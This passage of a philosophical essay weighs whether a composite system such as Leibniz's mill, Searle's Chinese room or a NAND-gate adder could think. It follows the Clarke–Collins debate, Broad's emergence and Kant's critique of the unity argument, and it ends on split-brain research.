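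Searle is right that the comparison is imperfect, but his dilemma leaves out the causal pattern shared by every machine that runs the program, which is what most of his opponents think matters. He has a better case when he says that he never argued from what people find imaginable. His premise about syntax may be mistaken, but he offers it as a point of logic, and a story about a dark room doesn't count against it unless the premise really depends on what we fail to notice in the Chinese room.

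Leibniz cannot use Searle's reply, because the wheels of the mill are not formal symbols. They have weight and push one another, so explaining perception in terms of them would give the kind of causal account that Searle accepts for light. The man with the magnet is surrounded by the light he is looking for and sees every relevant part move, yet he sincerely reports that there is no light. The luminous room therefore seems to count more against the mill, which the Churchlands do not discuss in the article, than against Searle's argument, which they designed it to answer.

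Still, the case proves only that such a report can be wrong. People came to accept Maxwell's theory because electromagnetic waves turned out to behave as light does. They travel at the same speed, for example, and reflect and bend in the same way. The theory also explains why the man sees nothing, since his eyes do not respond to waves of that length. A materialist who says that the mill perceives has no comparable theory. Until there is one, the luminous room gives us reason to suspend judgement about the mill, but not to think that it perceives.

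### Size and speed

The man with the magnet wrongly concludes that moving magnets can't produce light, because he waves his too slowly to produce visible light. Leibniz's visitor may make a similar mistake about thought, because the mill has been enlarged so much that he sees only its individual parts.

Leibniz and the mechanists agreed that a machine works the same way at any scale, so he could argue that a small machine is no more able to perceive than a large one. But the same premise implies that if the small machine does perceive, a proportionally enlarged copy perceives too, however unlikely that looks.

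We therefore have to ask why the huge machine seems so obviously mindless. We are confident that ordinary mills do not think because we know what they do, which is grind corn. But Leibniz asks us to suppose that the enlarged machine's structure makes it think, feel and perceive, and we have no experience of any such machine.

Churchland and Churchland put the number of neurons in a human brain at 10<sup>11</sup>, with an average of more than a thousand connections each, which makes at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections, or synapses. A synapse is roughly a thousandth of a millimetre across. If the brain were enlarged a million times, so that a visitor could walk through it like Leibniz's mill, each synapse would be about a metre wide and the whole brain about 150 kilometres across. A visitor who spent one second on each synapse would need more than three million years to see them all once,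 and would still have learned very little about how they work together.

*Searle's Inside Man*, an essay on the Chinese Room by the blogger zinbiel, objects to the mill mainly on the grounds that the visitor sees only a small part of the machine at a time and never takes in its organisation, so the failure to find a mind there reflects the visitor's limited view. The essay suggests that a more modest operator in Searle's room would admit to the same limitation, like someone reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

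This seems right about any human visitor, and it makes the picture much less persuasive. It does less to weaken Leibniz's principle, which concerns what a perfect intellect could conceive. Leibniz could let the visitor live for three million years, remember everything and see all the parts at once. The objection gives no reason to think that such a visitor could explain a perception. It shows only that our reaction to the imagined walk is not a reliable guide to whether the visitor could.

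Slowness might also keep us from recognising thought. The Churchlands note that one is tempted to call Searle's example unfair because a man with a rule book works so absurdly slowly. They report his answer that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. The luminous room example partly supports him, since slow electromagnetic waves are still electromagnetic waves. But we recognise thought in other people by how they respond to us within seconds. If a system took a century over each remark, we might not recognise its thinking even if it was there, just as we do not see the slow waves from the magnet.

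Imagining the machine enlarged and slowed down does have a legitimate use. When its workings are small, fast and hidden, it is easy to suppose that something in them must account for thought, and this is harder to assume once we can inspect them. Intuitions about scale can mislead us into either attributing thought to a machine or denying it, which is a reason to give them little weight on either side.

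### The explanatory gap

In 1983 Joseph Levine published an argument that resembles the mill but claims less. He argued that even if pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, this does not help us understand why their firing should feel the way pain does. Levine called this the *explanatory gap*. He did not conclude that pain is anything more than the firing of nerve fibres. In later work he wrote that the gap is in our understanding of nature and need not be in nature itself.

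Several philosophers have taken Leibniz to be making the same point. Crane disagrees, chiefly because Levine's subject is consciousness and Leibniz's is perception. That is a good reason not to read Levine's argument back into the *Monadology*. Still, Leibniz and Levine both begin with a full description of the physical parts and observe that something remains unexplained. Leibniz then applies his principle that whatever is natural is intelligible, and concludes that the parts do not perceive. Levine has no such principle, so he draws no conclusion about what pain is.

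Without the principle, there are several ways to account for the gap. It may be temporary, like the anatomist's ignorance of heredity. Colin McGinn has argued that it is permanent for human beings, because our minds are not equipped to grasp the explanation. Leibniz's principle allows this, since he requires only that *some* creature could understand, and we may not be that creature. Or there may be nothing further to understand. Levine compares this possibility to gravity. The laws seem to explain gravity completely, but they do not explain why the gravitational constant has the value it has. Leibniz excludes such brute facts, but only by relying on his view of what God would create.

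The mill argument still has supporters. Charles Landesman defended it in a 2011 book, though Crane treats him as an exception among philosophers, most of whom have not thought it refutes materialism. Alter, Kind and Howell's *Philosophy of Mind* (2024) includes the mill among fifty puzzles and thought experiments. It appears in the part on consciousness and dualism, which also covers the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience. Alongside that problem, the mill raises a question about physical explanation in general, one that does not depend on the mechanics of 1714.

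A defence along these lines needs a reason why any kind of physics would fall short, and David Chalmers has proposed one. He argues that physical theories describe how things are arranged and how they change. From such a description, he says, we can work out further facts about arrangement and change, but not what it is like to be in pain. Chalmers thus does what Leibniz asked of Bayle, since he identifies where the conflict lies instead of merely reporting that we are baffled. He can also explain why gravity is no counterexample, since attraction is entirely a matter of how things move. A materialist can still reply that experience is only a very complicated pattern of arrangement and change, but now has a definite premise to argue against.

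This defence helps Leibniz less than it seems to, because it works best for conscious experience. Understanding a question in Chinese is, at least in large part, being able to do things with it, such as connect it with what one knows and answer it sensibly. Facts about how parts are arranged and how they change might well explain those abilities. The same may be true of perception in Leibniz's sense, which even a dreamless sleeper has. He could reply that perception also requires a single subject in which the many things represented come together, and that no arrangement of parts would provide one. But he would then be relying on a claim about wholes and parts, and what the visitor to the mill can explain would no longer matter.

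## Can a whole have a power that none of its parts has?

Some arrangements of parts clearly give the whole something that the parts lack. If none could, Leibniz would not need his mill argument, and Toland and the defenders of the systems reply would be wrong from the start. One of these arrangements is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### An adding circuit

In binary notation, two is 10 and three is 11. Someone who adds two long binary numbers column by column adds up to three digits in each column, one from each number and one carried from the column to the right. The total is between zero and three, so it needs two digits, a sum digit that stays in the column and a carry digit that moves left. Engineers call a circuit that does this for one column a full adder.

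They can build one from nine copies of a single component, the NAND gate. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is either 0 or 1 (in practice, a low or a high voltage). The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. Here is the calculation 1 + 1 + 1, with A, B and C as the three digits to add:

| Gate | Where its inputs come from | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
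| 1 | A and B | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A and gate 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B and gate 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | gates 2 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | gate 4 and C | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 4 and 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 7 | C and gate 5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 8 | gates 6 and 7 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 9 | gates 1 and 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Gate 9 supplies the carry digit and gate 8 the sum digit, so the answer is 11 in binary, which is three. The circuit also gives the correct answer for the other seven combinations of input digits.

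None of the gates adds. Anything that adds three digits has to respond to all three and be able to give four different answers, whereas each gate receives two digits and gives one of two answers. Gate 9 is not even connected to A, B or C. It gives a 0 when it receives two 1s and a 1 otherwise.

The wiring only determines which gate's output becomes which gate's input. It doesn't change the rule that any gate follows. But if someone moves a single wire, so that gate 9 takes an input from gate 4 instead of gate 1, the circuit will output 10, which is binary for two, when given 0 + 0 + 0. All nine gates still work perfectly, but the circuit no longer adds correctly. Anyone who knows the rule for a NAND gate and has the list of connections can work out every output of either circuit.

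Leibniz knew that a machine could calculate although its parts only pushed one another. In 1673 he showed the Royal Society in London a calculating machine he had designed, and in 1679 he sketched another that would do binary arithmetic with rolling marbles. But he denied that perception could arise from parts pushing one another. Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins argued in print from 1706 to 1708 over whether consciousness could arise this way.

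### Clarke's particles and Collins's rose

The argument began with the theologian Henry Dodwell, who claimed on biblical grounds that the soul perishes at death unless God intervenes. Clarke, a clergyman and a prominent defender of Newton's physics, attacked Dodwell in an open letter. Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had been a friend of Locke, then attacked Clarke. Their exchange grew to more than 400 pages and went through six editions (Attfield 1977, *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*).

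Clarke relied on a single philosophical argument to try to show that the soul is not material. He thought that matter always consists of distinct parts, so no system of particles can be one conscious being unless every particle is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes his thought experiment. It starts with particles a mile apart, which nobody would take for a single conscious being. Clarke asked whether bringing them together until they touch would make them "any whit less truly distinct beings" than they were before.

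They would not, but he changes only how far apart the particles are. Nine gates would still add if they were a mile apart and joined by wires, but not if they lay unconnected in a heap. Clarke meant his conclusion to cover every possible "motion or composition", but his example doesn't test the kind of composition that makes an adder work, which is how each part responds to the others.

Collins answered with the example of a rose, which has the power to produce a sweet scent in us, though none of its particles has this power alone. He thought consciousness might likewise belong to a system of matter without belonging to any of its parts.

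Clarke replied by sorting everything that people call a quality of a whole into three classes:

- Real qualities, such as size and motion, which the parts have too. The height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar.
- Effects that the whole produces in something else, such as heat, colour, taste and sound. These are really qualities of the thing affected, for example of a person who sees the colour.
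- Mere names for the effects of certain motions. Clarke's examples were magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity.

Clarke argued that consciousness must be a real quality, because it is not a mere name and it belongs to the one who is conscious, not to some other thing on which the thinker acts. But if a brain were conscious in the way a wall is high, each of its particles would also have to be conscious, and a person would be what Attfield calls "a colony of little thinkers". Clarke concluded that consciousness does not belong to matter. He held that it is an *individual power*, which does not divide into lesser powers and which only a being without parts can have.

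Clarke's scheme works well for walls, and for Attfield's added example of a horse and cart, whose weight is the sum of the weights of the horse, the wheels and the bodywork. It works badly for the rose, because Clarke put that example among the effects produced in something else, as if Collins had meant the smell. Collins objected that he meant whatever in the rose causes the smell, which is there even if nobody smells it.

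### The argument from ignorance

In his *Reply* of 1707, excerpted in Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?*, Collins called Clarke's whole procedure an "*Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*", an argument from ignorance, because Clarke had listed the kinds of quality he knew of and assumed there could be no others. To prove his point, Clarke needed to show that no system of matter could have a power unless that power was the sum of powers of the same kind in its parts.

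Collins then described how particles with different kinds of powers might unite in one operation and produce a power unlike any that a particle has alone. The united powers of the parts would cause the new power, so it would not be an effect without a cause. Each particle of a brain could contribute to thinking without itself thinking, just as the parts of something sweet do not taste sweet when separated.

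This answers one of the main worries behind Clarke's position, that a whole with more in it than its parts would have got something from nothing. The gates and their connections fully explain the adder's ability to add. But this defends only a possibility. Collins has not said which powers would combine to make a thought, or why their combination would be a thought and not just a complicated motion.

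Collins also considered two hypotheses about matter. Its particles might differ from one another, as the parts of a clock do, or all matter might be the same, so that every difference between kinds of things comes from how they are organised. He preferred the second hypothesis. The full adder illustrates it on a small scale, since its gates are interchangeable and only the wiring distinguishes it from a circuit that gives wrong answers.

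### The eye, the musical instrument and the circle

Collins's best example is the eye. A lump of matter still has size after someone divides or rearranges it, and it may still move. But "divide or vary the least part of the Eye", he wrote, and its power to contribute to seeing is completely gone. He exaggerated, since people can see with slightly damaged eyes, but the contrast is good. Piling a wall's bricks in a heap doesn't change their total weight, but rearranging the parts of an eye or the wires of an adder stops it from working.

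Clarke replied that the eye's power to see is not a real quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as wavering over this, perhaps because he could tell how implausible it was, and notes that his class of mere names kept growing as the exchange went on. He could also have said that the adder's "adding" is just our name for some movements of electric current, or that it exists only in the person who reads the voltages as digits. This is partly right, because the circuit has no numbers in it unless somebody takes high voltages to be 1s. But its pattern of response to voltages is there whatever anyone calls it, and moving a wire changes that pattern. A working eye differs from a broken one in the same way, and it is hard to see how a mere name could make that difference.

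To clarify his point, Collins distinguished two senses of "powers of the same kind": *numerical*, for specific qualities such as roundness, and *generical*, for broad ones such as shape. A round body's shape comes from the shapes of its parts, but its roundness isn't the sum of many small roundnesses. Likewise, an instrument's power to make a harmonious sound is not a sum of harmonious powers in its pieces. If consciousness is a specific kind of motion, it could result from motions in the brain that are not themselves conscious.

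Clarke answered both examples. As Attfield explains, every point on a circle or an arc of it is the same distance from one centre, so the two fit the same formula and are similar enough for Clarke's purpose. Harmony, Clarke said, is only sound in the mind, where it comes from sounds, and only motion in the instrument, where it comes from motions. He then asked how consciousness could be of the same kind as motion at all. Against Collins, he quoted the materialist Hobbes's claim that motion can never result in anything "but mere Motion still".

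Attfield finds a gap in Clarke's treatment of the circle, since the qualities of a whole follow from those of its parts only if we also state how the parts are placed. Two half-circles make a circle if they are joined one way and an S if they are joined another, so we can't work out which shape they make from a description of the half-circles alone. If Clarke grants this for shapes, as he easily can, he admits that some truths about a whole depend on how its parts are arranged, which is what Collins needed.

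The remaining disagreement is about how broadly to define the kinds. Clarke's principle is false if the kinds are narrow, because a circle isn't made of circles and an adder isn't made of adders. With broader kinds it seems true of both examples, because a shape comes from shapes and a pattern of voltages from voltages. But this broad version counts against thinking matter only if consciousness differs in kind from everything a brain does, as a colour differs from a shape. Clarke was sure that it does, while Collins suggested only that consciousness might be a kind of motion and gave little reason to believe it.

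### A memory of a fair

The two also disagreed about what happens when the matter in a system changes. Clarke held that an oak that has lost a particle is, strictly speaking, a different oak, and that one substance can't transfer its qualities to another. On his view, a brain whose particles have all been replaced can't hold a true memory of what happened to the earlier brain.

Collins imagined remembering at forty that someone had taken him to a fair when he was five, although no particle of his body was the same. He explained that he must have recalled the event from time to time, and that each recollection imprinted it again on the matter then in his brain. He thought this also accounted for forgetting, because an impression he didn't renew would disappear along with the particles that carried it.

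This is a clever use of organisation, and it fits the adder, which would keep adding if an engineer replaced its gates one at a time. It also partly meets the demand for a mechanism, which Collins had not met elsewhere. But the mechanism explains only how a brain could keep a record. Clarke wanted to know how the record could belong to anyone's consciousness, and Collins had nothing new to say about that.

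### Who won

In *Can Matter Think?*, Marleen Rozemond traces Clarke's position to his demand that the real qualities of a composite be of the same kind as those of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks Clarke won the debate. On her view, Collins gave up the crucial point when he accepted that this demand applies to powers in the broad sense. The encyclopedia's own account is that Collins conceded nothing and the debate ended in a stand-off.

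To prove that God exists, Locke had claimed in his *Essay* that matter without thought could never produce a thinking being. Clarke pointed out that this seemed to rule out Locke's other suggestion, that suitably organised matter might think. Collins answered that Locke's two claims concerned different situations. Matter could not produce thought if nothing else existed, but an omnipotent God could give thought to matter.

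That reply makes Locke's position consistent, but it is awkward for Collins. If matter thinks because God adds the power, then its organisation does not produce the thought, and the comparison with the eye and the clock no longer explains anything. Leibniz had already rejected this sort of addition as a perpetual miracle.

Collins did better when he turned Clarke's argument against him. Clarke believed the soul was extended in space. Whatever is extended seems to have parts, so by Clarke's own reasoning the soul could not be conscious. Clarke answered that the soul, like space, is extended but impossible to tear apart. Collins thought God might have made some matter that could not be torn apart either, in which case that matter should also be able to think.

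Later science has favoured Collins's general idea more than his account of consciousness. William Uzgalis cites molecules, cells and organs, all discovered or understood long after the debate, as evidence that many properties depend on organisation. Attfield doesn't think this vindicates Collins. He agrees that a horse can run though its nerves and muscles can't, but concludes that consciousness belongs to the living animal or human being rather than to the brain, as Collins held.

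### Leibniz on what an aggregate is

Leibniz agreed with Clarke that nothing with parts is a true individual, but he had a more general reason. In a 1687 letter to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a being made by aggregation "obtains its reality from nowhere but that of its constituents". An army, for example, has no reality beyond that of its soldiers. If the soldiers were themselves only aggregates, we would have to look to their parts for whatever is real in them, and Leibniz thought this search must end in substances without parts.

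A defender of organisation could accept all this and reply that an army is not just a number of soldiers but also the way they are related. Leibniz's answer is in his last letter to Clarke, written in 1716, when the two were disputing whether space is anything more than the relations among bodies. In section 47 he considers two lines, L and M, where L is longer than M. We can think of their ratio as something true of L, that it is longer than M, or as something true of M, that it is shorter than L. But we can also think of the ratio without starting from either line, and Leibniz asks what the ratio belongs to when we think of it this way.

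Leibniz argued that the ratio between two lines, L and M, does not belong to L alone or to M alone. He said it cannot belong to both either, because it would then have "one leg in one, and the other in the other", and he thought that every property must be in a single subject. He concluded that the ratio is "a mere ideal thing", though a useful one to consider.

He had told the Jesuit Bartholomew Des Bosses much the same two years earlier. Fatherhood is in David and sonship in Solomon, he said, but the relation common to the two men is only in the mind, even though it is based on how each of them is. In 1716 he added that the relations that join monads are really in none of the monads, and exist only in a mind that considers them together.

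Applied to the mill, this gives an argument that does not depend on what the visitor can explain:

1. A perception is a real state, and a real state belongs to a single subject.
2. A mill is many things, and only the relations among them make it one mill.
3. Those relations belong to none of the parts, and are supplied by a mind that considers the parts together.
4. So no perception belongs to the mill as a whole.

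If this is right, the systems reply has nothing to attribute understanding to. The operator, the ledger and the notes are real (or at least their ultimate constituents are), but "the system" is a way of thinking about them. Its unity therefore depends on a mind, so it would be odd to use it to explain one.

Leibniz accepted that claims about relations can be true whatever we think about them. L is longer than M because of how long each line is. In the *New Essays* he compares relations to eternal truths, whose reality depends on God's understanding, not ours. An engineer who describes the adder's wiring therefore says something true, but for Leibniz the wiring is not a further thing that could have states of its own.

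### If relations are real

The weakest step is the assumption that every property has exactly one subject. Bertrand Russell, who published a book on Leibniz in 1900, thought Leibniz had been misled by the idea that every statement ascribes a predicate to a single subject. Modern logic doesn't require this. "Longer than" is true of two lines taken in order, and it need not belong to either one. Replacing the relation with separate facts about each line doesn't eliminate relations. If L is three metres long and M is two, L is longer only because three is greater than two, and "greater than" is another relation.

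Causal connections make the case stronger. Moving one wire in the adder changes the answer, even if nobody is looking. The natural explanation is that gate 9 now responds to gate 4, which is a fact about the two gates together.

Leibniz has a reply, because he held that no created substance acts on another, though their changes agree, as those of soul and body do. On this view, one gate only seems to affect another, because the changes that arise separately in the substances underlying each gate are in harmony. The reply is consistent, but it requires denying that one gate really affects the next. Anyone who thinks it does should reject the reply, and then has no reason to call the connection between the gates merely ideal.

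If relations are real, organisation is a real feature of the world that can explain what a system does, and Leibniz can't dismiss the systems reply just because it appeals to organisation. But it doesn't follow that organised systems perceive. The grains in a heap of sand also stand in real relations of distance and pressure, and nobody thinks this makes the heap one thinker. Leibniz himself saw that relations might be real without uniting the things they relate. He discussed with Des Bosses whether God could add a "substantial bond" to a group of monads to make them a single composite substance, though scholars disagree about whether he believed in such bonds. A critic of Leibniz who accepts real relations still has to answer his claim that a single thought needs a single subject.

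### Broad's distinction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Anthony Collins*, George Henry Lewes was the first philosopher to call the new powers of wholes "emergent", in 1875. Historians usually trace British emergentism back to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), but Collins had drawn a similar distinction long before. The encyclopedia's *Emergent Properties* presents the British emergentists as rejecting the choice between an immaterial soul and a materialism that reduces everything to its parts.

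Philosophers have since used the word for two different claims. William Wimsatt counts a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even if we can explain it fully. Adding is emergent in that sense. C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), required much more.

Broad considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. He called its properties emergent if every whole made of the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation has them, but nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave separately or in other arrangements. He contrasted this with *mechanism*, the view that such a deduction is always possible in principle. Like the adder, a clock clearly allows such a deduction, because its behaviour follows from the arrangement of its springs and wheels together with laws that also hold outside clocks.

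Broad thought that chemical compounds were probably emergent. No one in 1925 could have worked out from studying hydrogen and oxygen separately how they would combine. Within a few years, physicists were using the new quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, which makes this example look much weaker. It had the fault Collins had found in Clarke, of assuming that what nobody could yet explain would never be explained.

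His example of smell has lasted better. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict the structure of ammonia and everything it would do to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But without having smelled ammonia or been told about its smell, the archangel could not predict what it would smell like, or that it would smell at all. Collins's rose therefore has both kinds of power, because the archangel could deduce how its particles affect a nose but not that it smells sweet.

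Leibniz could have agreed with Broad about what the archangel cannot do, since he too thought that no intellect could derive a perception from the parts of a machine. But Leibniz also held that natural powers are intelligible, so he concluded that the machine does not perceive. Broad allowed that nature might contain basic laws, discoverable only by observation, that connect certain arrangements of matter with certain experiences.

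Leibniz's side still has defenders. Goff, in *Experiences Don’t Sum*, reports Galen Strawson's argument that if experience could emerge from matter in a way that not even God could understand, then anything could emerge from anything. This seems too strong, because a law can be basic and still be strict. If Broad is right, the same arrangement always brings the same experience, and the wrong kind of arrangement never brings it. Woodward, following Elanor Taylor, adds that an emergent phenomenon need only be beyond the familiar scientific kind of explanation, not beyond all explanation.

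### Which kind each argument needs

The mill argument allows a whole to have any power that someone could deduce from its parts and their arrangement. Given enough time, Leibniz's visitor might work out that the machine adds, plays chess or answers letters. Leibniz excludes only powers, such as perception, that he thinks do not follow intelligibly from the parts.

The systems reply, at least in its functionalist form, needs understanding to be a deducible power, one that follows from how the parts are organised. Otherwise its defenders cannot extend their claim from brains to silicon, or to a man with a library. Adding is deducible in this way, since nobody has to test whether an adder made of water pipes really adds if its parts respond to one another in the right pattern.

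Broad's kind of emergence would help defenders of the systems reply much less. His laws apply to wholes made of the same kinds of parts in the same kinds of relation. If understanding emerges from neurons by such a law, it may not emerge from ink and paper in the same pattern, and we could find out only by experience. This is close to Searle's position. The basic law might depend only on the pattern, whatever the material, and then the room would understand after all. But we would need evidence for that law, and the room's good answers could not be that evidence, since Searle and his critics already agree about the answers.

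Much of what we call understanding looks deducible. In Schank's story of the burned hamburger, we could deduce from a complete description of the program and the machine why it answers that the man did not eat, what it would have answered if the hamburger had been perfect, and which stored information made the difference. Searle's objection remains that the symbols mean nothing to the system. Defenders of the systems reply therefore have to show either that meaning also follows from the organisation, or that it follows once we include the system's connections with real restaurants and hamburgers.

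## Does a single thought need a thinker without parts?

Leibniz would still have an argument against a thinking mill even if relations are real and a visitor could explain everything the mill does. The thought that an angry man left a restaurant has several components, and one thinker has to have them all. If the components were in different wheels, no wheel would have the whole thought, and Leibniz would deny that the mill had it.

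This argument from unity doesn't depend on what anyone can explain. It would apply to wheels, neurons and any particles that physicists may yet discover:

1. A single thought can have several components.
2. If something with parts has such a thought, then either the components lie in different parts or one part has them all.
3. If they lie in different parts, nothing has the whole thought.
4. If one part has them all, that part is the real thinker, and the same question arises about its own parts.
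5. So the real thinker has no parts.

The third step goes from "no part has the thought" to "nothing has it". Block's example of Bill and the uranium sales shows that inferences of this form can fail. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to think that thoughts differ from sales in this respect.

### A verse and a sentence

Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called this argument the "Achilles" of its kind, meaning the strongest, and stated it fairly before rejecting it. Its supporters grant that many things acting together can have one external effect. The motion of a body, for example, is the combined motion of its parts. But they hold that a thought is internal to the thinker, so if a composite thing had a thought, each part would have only a piece of it. Kant compares these pieces to the words of a verse. If several beings each had one word, their words would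 never add up to the thought of the whole verse.

In the standard English translation, the argument's conclusion is that no thought can belong to "what is essentially composite". Wilson corrects this to "the composite as composite", which makes it clearer that the argument is against the idea that a thing could think because it has many parts that act together. Toland held that idea, and so do defenders of the systems reply.

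William James uses a similar example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each man thinks of his word, James says there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

James was attacking the theory that our mental states are compounds of smaller mental states. He compares it to the mistake of thinking that *a*² + *b*² equals (*a* + *b*)², when for 2 and 3 the first is 13 and the second is 25. An idea of *a* and a separate idea of *b* are not an idea of *a* and *b* together. In the combined idea, what knows *a* also knows *b*, but this need not be true of the separate ideas. If a hundred feelings gave rise to a consciousness of the whole group, he says, that consciousness would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the others.

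Both examples are convincing, but the beings in them don't interact. Similarly, nine unconnected gates can't add numbers. Mickevich's students translated a sentence together because they passed their results on. We can doubt that the stadium understood the sentence, but James's row of men could not even have translated one. The examples show that dividing up the words isn't enough to produce a thought, but they leave open whether something could think a sentence whose words lay in different parts of it.

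James also argued that things never combine by themselves. Muscle fibres, for instance, pull together only because they pull on the same tendon. Believers in the soul concluded that separate ideas must act on a soul, which then has the combined idea. James left that possibility open but described another, in which the brain does the combining before there is any feeling. For example, thousands of vibrations a second might reach the ear and set off one slow process in the cortex, and a single feeling of a musical tone would correspond to that process as a whole.

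This possibility is a problem for the second step of the argument, which assumes that a composite thinker must keep the components of its thoughts among its parts. On James's account, the parts of the brain contain no pieces of the feeling. Near the end of the chapter, he acknowledges the difficulty that, if only atoms are real, an "entire brain-process" is just a multitude of motions that an onlooker groups together. Leibniz said the same of every aggregate. But anyone who accepts that the connections in an adding circuit are real has no reason to treat the brain's connections differently.

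### Kant's criticism

Kant thought the whole argument depended on one claim, that many representations can form a single thought only in "the absolute unity of the thinking subject". He considered the ways someone might know this and concluded that none works.

The claim that a single thought needs a thinker without parts is not true by definition. A complex thought is one thought with many components. Its unity is *collective*, and the concept of such a thought leaves open whether it belongs to several substances acting together, as the motion of a body does. The argument's supporters say that thoughts differ from motions in this respect, but they can't derive the difference from the concept of a thought.

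Kant believed that we can know, without relying on experience, some truths that go beyond definitions, such as that every event has a cause. But he held that we know these only as conditions of experiencing objects, never from concepts alone. Experience can't establish that a single thought needs a thinker without parts either, because it shows us how things are but not that they must be so, and nobody encounters an absolute unity in experience.

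Kant then explains why the claim seems obvious. We can picture a thinking being only by putting ourselves in its place, which we don't do with anything else we study. When we do this, each of us thinks "I think", and we can't divide this "I". Kant grants that "the whole of the thought could be divided and distributed among many subjects", but he denies that the "I" could be divided in this way.

He replies that the "I" is simple because it is empty. It refers to whoever is thinking without describing that thinker. A dot that marks a city on a map has no districts, but we would not conclude that the city has none. Likewise, we cannot infer whether the thinker is simple from the simplicity of its representation.

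Kant makes a related point about identity over time in the next part of the *Critique*. When one elastic ball hits another, it can pass on its whole motion. He imagines a series of substances that pass on their mental states in the same way, along with the consciousness of them. The last substance would remember all the earlier states as its own, although they had belonged to others. Wilson suggests that Kant may have intended this only to make his opponents' definition of a person look absurd. Even so, the example shows how a thinker could be certain that it had been a single substance throughout and be wrong.

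This gives materialists only limited help, because Kant shows that nobody has proved a composite can't think but doesn't argue that one can. Wilson points out that Kant held the self to be unknowable, so he did not see himself as opening the way to a natural explanation of thought. Kant also argued that a simple soul might not differ from matter, since whatever underlies the appearance of matter could itself be simple and think. That argument depends on his theory that bodies are only appearances, but his criticism of the argument from unity doesn't, and it seems correct.

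### What cooperation leaves out

A defender can stop claiming to have a proof and appeal to our own experience instead. Imagine two people shopping together, one who cannot smell and one who is blind. By cooperating, they can pick out every green thing that smells of cabbage. But neither experiences the colour together with the smell, and few of us would say that the pair does.

Wilson's case of someone who sees green and smells cabbage raises the same problem within a single brain. Cooperation between the brain's parts might explain how the person finds the cabbage, but it doesn't obviously explain why the colour and the smell belong to one consciousness.

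This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that the thinker has no parts. We find the green and the smell together in our experience, but we don't find a partless thing that has them. A partless soul doesn't explain much either, because we would still want to know how it could have two such different sensations at once, and why they are together in it.

According to the organisational answer, components belong to one thought when they are jointly available to the same inferences, reports and actions. Someone who sees green and smells cabbage can infer that there is a cabbage on the stall, say that the green thing smells, and reach for it because of both sensations. The processes underlying the two sensations need only be able to affect the same later processes, so no region of the brain has to contain both sensations.

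The two shoppers have only a little of this. They can exchange words such as "green", but neither can compare the exact shade with the exact smell. Suppose somebody connected their brains so closely that every detail available to one was immediately available to the other. The organisational answer implies that there would eventually be a single thinker. Each of us already has two brain hemispheres in roughly this position, so the implication is less strange than it sounds.

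A defender of the argument from unity will object that joint availability might only result from experiencing things together. Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, report and action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it. The organisational answer explains the unity of access, but it explains the unity of experience only if the two occur together. Surgery that cuts the main connection between the brain's hemispheres provides a partial test of whether they do.

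### Split-brain patients

That connection is the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres that surgeons sometimes cut to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. James had already argued in 1890 that such cuts count against the idea that mental atoms fuse by themselves, because atoms that did so could still meet across the gap. The psychologist William McDougall, who believed in a soul distinct from the brain, expected his own mind to stay whole if a surgeon cut his corpus callosum, according to Corballis (2010).

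The operation seemed to do patients surprisingly little harm until Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962), in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man*, reported deficits in a 48-year-old war veteran. The standard tests rely on how the brain's hemispheres divide their work. An image to the left of the point where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. An image to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

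*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic result, in which a patient shown an object on the left denied seeing anything but picked out the correct object with the left hand. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why. In another experiment, he guessed aloud at a digit shown on his left while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he got it right. This looks like two thinkers helping each other, though de Haan and colleagues note that it could also be one thinker who knows the answer and has trouble saying it.

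Many researchers concluded that the operation creates two conscious subjects. But Jarrett (2017) points out that the original evidence was mostly descriptive. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients more systematically, after scans confirmed that the cut was complete. They showed images in various places and had the patients respond with the left hand, the right hand or speech. To measure conscious awareness, they also asked how confident the patients were.

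Both patients could tell that an image was present anywhere in view. They recognised its location, orientation and identity far more often than chance, whichever way they answered and even when they were confident. If there were two separate perceivers, each should respond well only by the means that its own hemisphere controls. Yet the patients could not compare an image on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides visual perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

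In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) think that two streams of consciousness could produce the same results. Tiny movements of the eyes or face might carry information from one hemisphere to the other, some deeper brain connections survive the operation, and either hemisphere can direct either arm in simple pointing. An earlier patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer over larger ones. He admitted he counted silently until a number "stood out".

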